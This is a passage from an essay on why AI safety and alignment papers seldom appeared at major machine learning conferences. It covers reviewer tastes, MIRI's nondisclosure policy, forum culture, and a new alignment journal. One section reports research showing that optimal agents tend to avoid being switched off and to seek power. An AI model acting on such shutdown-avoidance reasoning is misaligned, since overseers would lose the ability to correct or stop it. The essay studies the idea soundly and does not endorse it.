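| Novelty | 77% |

By contrast, 32 per cent of the papers mentioned any need in society, and only two mentioned that the work might do harm. The papers usually claimed novelty for a method or theoretical result, and very few claimed it for a philosophical argument, a synthesis of earlier work or the use of an old method in a new area. *Concrete Problems* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* consist largely of argument and synthesis, so they had little in common with the papers that did best at these conferences.

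However, the sample contains no rejected papers, so it shows what successful authors emphasised, which may differ from what reviewers required. If 96 per cent of rejected papers also emphasised performance, doing so gave authors no advantage. Birhane and colleagues also selected papers by citations, which depend more on later readers than on reviewers. The labels required judgement too. Pairs of annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time, but their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate after correcting for chance.

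In an appendix to their preprint, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on their labels and ran them on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. Claims about performance seemed to become more common over time, but the researchers warned that this result needed checking. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves to later work whether a paper's stated values are related to its citations or funding.

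The accepted safety papers suggest that conferences did prefer theorems and measured gains, but not rigidly. NIPS published the sequel on safe interruptibility, which had no experiments, and the Occam's razor paper, which offered no method, but both contained proofs. Such a preference would have counted against research agendas and conceptual arguments much more than against safety as a subject.

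### Equations and benchmark gains

Some machine learning researchers thought this preference also harmed ordinary papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised the use of mathematics to impress readers, which they called "mathiness". Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced researcher had told him that a draft needed more equations. The researcher did not approve of this but thought equations persuaded reviewers, even when they were hard to follow.

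One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than people use Adam for, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Steinhardt also criticised one of his own papers for including a theoretical discussion that had little to do with its algorithm.

Lipton and Steinhardt similarly complained that authors often changed several things at once without testing which change had improved the benchmark results. In one case, a series of improvements credited to new network designs turned out to come from better tuning of the training settings. With equally careful tuning, a standard design from 1997 beat the new ones.

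They suspected that overworked reviewers fell back on a checklist and rewarded formulaic papers over more ambitious ones, though they called this speculation. Reviewers did not always reward mathematics, however, and complained about the theorems in Turner's 2020 side-effects paper.

Lipton and Steinhardt also argued that conferences should accept critical writing, because neither an algorithm nor an experiment can settle whether a problem is worth studying. They wrote their own paper for an ICML workshop on debates in machine learning.

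### MIRI's decision to keep results private

MIRI gave the clearest reasons for not publishing. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered what happens to the equation "8 plus infinity equals infinity" if you subtract infinity from both sides, and concepts he later learned from mathematicians cleared up his confusion. He thought researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

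One reason for MIRI's secrecy was that its insights might also help people build more capable AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation, which makes the result more reliable but does not make computers faster. Probability theory helped researchers discover modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its work would resemble, so it preferred to wait before releasing anything.

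Researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer held back ideas that might be dangerous to publish. Writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas, since machine learning researchers were not even using logical induction. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism.

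This policy explains only part of the gap. MIRI adopted it near the end of the period, after UAI and TARK had published papers by its researchers. The policy kept results off the web entirely, so it cannot explain why so many public preprints and forum posts never became conference papers. It also did not cover everyone at MIRI. Hubinger said that his own research there would remain public by default.

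In a footnote to *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that he knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they used to be confused about something and were now "a little bit less confused". Such a result often sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an achievement. He apologised that his papers for academic publication did a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about. His decision not to submit was partly a response to what he thought reviewers wanted.

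### Speed, expertise and the cost of submitting

Other alignment researchers complained that peer review was slow, with four months considered a good turnaround. They also said that few reviewers knew the alignment literature, so reviewers often objected to side issues or put little effort into their reviews. On a forum, an author could post at any time, at any length, and get comments from people who already knew the background. Some researchers thought that this feedback, along with colleagues' comments on drafts, made formal review unnecessary.

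Others had little choice about staying out of the proceedings. Many alignment researchers had never been trained to write a paper that a machine learning conference would accept, a skill that PhD students spend much of their first year or two learning. Some gave up on conferences after bad experiences. One independent researcher wanted to publish but had nobody to teach them how.

Researchers also disagreed about whether conference papers were worth the effort. In *What are good alignment conference papers?*, adamShimi (2021) mentioned regular debates about whether alignment researchers should push for more mainstream publications, and asked for good examples. Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, replied with 14 papers he had worked on. Conferences had accepted 12 of them, including nine at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the other two were under review. He listed only one of the 14 under alignment.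 Most of the rest were about how models handle unfamiliar inputs or how to measure their abilities.

Hendrycks had chosen to work on deep learning with images and text partly because the field had many more researchers than reinforcement learning, which made it a better place to build a safety community. He also thought that work on gridworlds was less likely to last. His record shows that someone with safety aims could publish regularly at the main conferences. But he mostly studied different questions from other alignment researchers, so his record is not evidence that the conferences would have accepted papers on theirs.

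### An old argument as a NeurIPS theorem

One of those questions was whether AI systems would tend to seek power. In a 2008 essay, *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro argued informally that almost any goal gives an advanced AI system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Turner and colleagues turned a version of this argument into theorems about Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2021.

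In a small example, an agent can turn left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other final states. If each of the four states gets a random reward from the same distribution, the best one is on the right three times out of four, so the best policy avoids being switched off for 75 per cent of reward functions. This happens because more outcomes are available if the agent keeps running, even if it doesn't value survival itself.

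Krakovna thought the work was useful for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. She had often recommended it to colleagues at DeepMind, especially those working on reinforcement learning, and thought "a formal neurips paper makes a much better reference for that audience" than Omohundro's essay. Critics of conferences tended to overlook this reason to submit. A forum post may satisfy readers who already accept an argument, but sceptics may want definitions, proofs and some sign that outsiders have checked them.

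Her comparison changes two things at once, because the theorems were more formal than the essay and were also published at NeurIPS. A preprint with the same proofs might have persuaded her colleagues just as well. The theorems also prove less than Omohundro claimed. They apply to agents that act optimally for randomly chosen reward functions, and they do not show that training a neural network will produce such an agent.

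The acceptance is consistent with reviewers preferring theorems, since the paper presented its claim about agents avoiding shutdown as a theorem. But it also suggests that some of the informal work was not ready for a conference until someone had made it precise.

Acceptance also did not reliably predict what authors later thought of their own work. In a separate comment, Krakovna agreed with Turner that impact measures, the penalties for side effects that both had developed, were "not super useful for alignment" except for clarifying ideas. She had stopped working on them, although NeurIPS had accepted papers on them from both their teams in 2020. Turner also wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner.

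### The case against unreviewed research

Critics have good reasons to worry about a field that does much of its work on its own forums. Readers there share many assumptions, so they may overlook the same mistakes. A high score from them measures a post's popularity, not its correctness. Comments are also unevenly distributed, and a long technical post may get no careful reading at all. Alignment researchers have raised some of these worries themselves. One feared that they would form cliques whose members felt good about their work without answering outside criticism, and that a sense of urgency would lead to damaging logical mistakes.

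Undefined terms are another problem. Lipton and Steinhardt pointed to an equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as single numbers, although neither term has one agreed meaning. They also criticised names that make a technique sound human, such as "fear" in the paper on intrinsic fear that Lipton himself had presented at a NIPS safety workshop.

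Conference reviewers caught problems in safety papers. One found a missing condition in a proof about interrupting several agents, and another told Mindermann and Armstrong that Everitt and colleagues had already proved one of their theorems. An author whose only readers are friends may never hear about such problems. Private research is even harder to check, and Soares accepted that MIRI would get less outside feedback.

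A common reply is that peer review does not guarantee rigour. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collected disputed papers that had passed it. One of them, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022, claimed that a way of condensing datasets could protect people's privacy. Other researchers replied that the method was no more private than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that finding and demonstrating a deep flaw usually takes much longer than the few weeks reviewers have.

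But their evidence does not favour forums over conferences. They complained that criticism on blogs and social media also lacks expert scrutiny, and that an author's personal following can decide a dispute. Researchers who publish a flawed conference paper can then dismiss valid criticism because only their own work has passed peer review. They concluded that conferences should review critiques too.

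Another reply is that some ideas need time before anyone can make them precise. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, whose insights James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. But Faraday published his experiments and Maxwell learned from them, which weakens the comparison. Lipton and Steinhardt gave a more modest version of the reply. They acknowledged that high standards could keep out unusual and speculative ideas, and said they would rather see an idea shared than withheld because it could not meet their standards.

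The critics' case is persuasive for proofs and experiments, which an outside expert can check. It is less persuasive for early conceptual work, where a reviewer may have little to say beyond whether the argument is clear, though an outsider could still ask what a term means. The objection also applies better to some absent papers than to others. The amplification preprint had an algorithm, experiments and a baseline, so a lack of rigour does not obviously explain its absence.

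### One paper at two conferences

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* is a rare paper with some evidence of both a rejection and a later acceptance. It began as a forum report of the same name, which introduced existing arguments about misalignment to people who knew machine learning and described how training might produce a very capable AI system with goals that people do not want. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) turned the report into a preprint and posted four versions between August 2022 and February 2023.

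ICML then rejected the paper, according to *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a post on a forum that mocks the community around LessWrong. The post linked to Ngo's complaint on Twitter and described the community's beliefs as science-fiction myths about a robot apocalypse. That description attacks the paper's premises but does not identify a flaw in its reasoning. The authors posted a fifth version in September 2023, and ICLR published the paper in its 2024 proceedings. In that version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) call it a position paper.

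Chance alone may explain the two decisions, since the NeurIPS experiments showed that two committees often disagree about the same paper. The authors also had time to revise it, the conferences had different reviewers, and interest in AI risk was growing quickly. Outsiders cannot tell which of these factors mattered without ICML's reviews. But ICLR did accept a conceptual argument with no new algorithm to compare with a baseline, so a preference for measurable gains did not always keep such work out.

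Persistence also matters because acceptance depends partly on chance. If a borderline paper has a 40 per cent chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting in somewhere rises to 64 per cent after two attempts and 78 per cent after three. An academic who needs publications may keep trying, while a researcher at a non-profit may leave the preprint online after one rejection. The academic would then have more papers in the proceedings, even if both researchers' papers were equally good.

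Luck, however, cannot explain why a whole subject is missing. Random decisions would reject some good safety papers and accept some weak ones, but they would do the same in other subjects. For safety papers as a group to be missing, something else would have to lower their chances of acceptance or the number submitted.

### Room for risks and arguments

Organisers have since created more places for work that does not fit the usual pattern. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety in 2022. Its organisers believed it was the first at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers, on topics such as robustness, detecting unexpected behaviour and alignment, and half for authors who explained well how their research related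 to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it.

The second set of prizes suggests that the organisers expected many authors to omit this discussion unless someone paid them to include it. Reviewers had often judged safety papers without discussing such risks. But the prizes were for a workshop, so they did not show that main-track reviewers would welcome such a discussion.

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS opened one in 2025. Reviewers in these tracks can judge an argument without expecting a new method, much as Lipton and Steinhardt had suggested in 2018. The tracks are evidence that organisers saw a gap in the main programme, though the gap affected all subjects, not only safety. The yearly counts of safety papers do not separate position papers from the rest, so it is unclear how many safety researchers have used the tracks.

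Schaeffer and colleagues wanted another track for papers that refute or criticise earlier ones. They noted that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as less than a decade before, while the number of qualified reviewers had grown much more slowly. A shortage of reviewers makes mistakes more likely in every subject, but perhaps especially with unusual papers, which few people can judge.

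### A journal for alignment

In 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who had helped compile the 2020 database of safety research, announced a peer-reviewed journal called *Alignment*. They intended it for work that needs more careful assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to do well at a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a well-known benchmark. The journal would focus at first on foundational research, including the theory of agents, formal safety proofs and ways of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge.

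The founders thought that every existing type of venue had a serious weakness:

| Venue | What the founders thought it lacked |
|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | Interest in long-term understanding, and reviewers with enough time, motivation and range |
| Traditional journals | Speed, and familiarity with alignment research |
| Workshops | Reliable filtering, and publications that count towards a career |
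| Preprints and forums | Careful expert review of anything but the most popular work |

This account combines reviewers' tastes, authors' incentives and a shortage of suitable experts. It comes from people with an interest in showing that a new journal is needed. The main conferences were also accepting far more safety papers by then than in 2019, so the account is more plausible for foundational work than for safety as a whole. The 2026 count includes few agent foundations papers, which could mean that conferences reject them or that few people write and submit them.

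The journal planned to improve reviews by paying for them, probably $500 to $2,000 each. Under one proposed formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, with double pay for an excellent review and an extra $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would earn $600. One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public abstract describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The founders had tried payments and reviewer abstracts with the proceedings of a 2025 conference, for about $850 per paper.

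The journal's advisers included Irving and Krakovna, who had both published safety papers at NeurIPS. The founders expected to start accepting submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

One reader asked whether the journal would consider speculative philosophy, which the reader thought was central to alignment. The founders were cautious because they would need an editor who could judge it, and they worried that even a slight impression of softness could damage a new technical journal. They suggested that supporters of such work compile a list of good examples.
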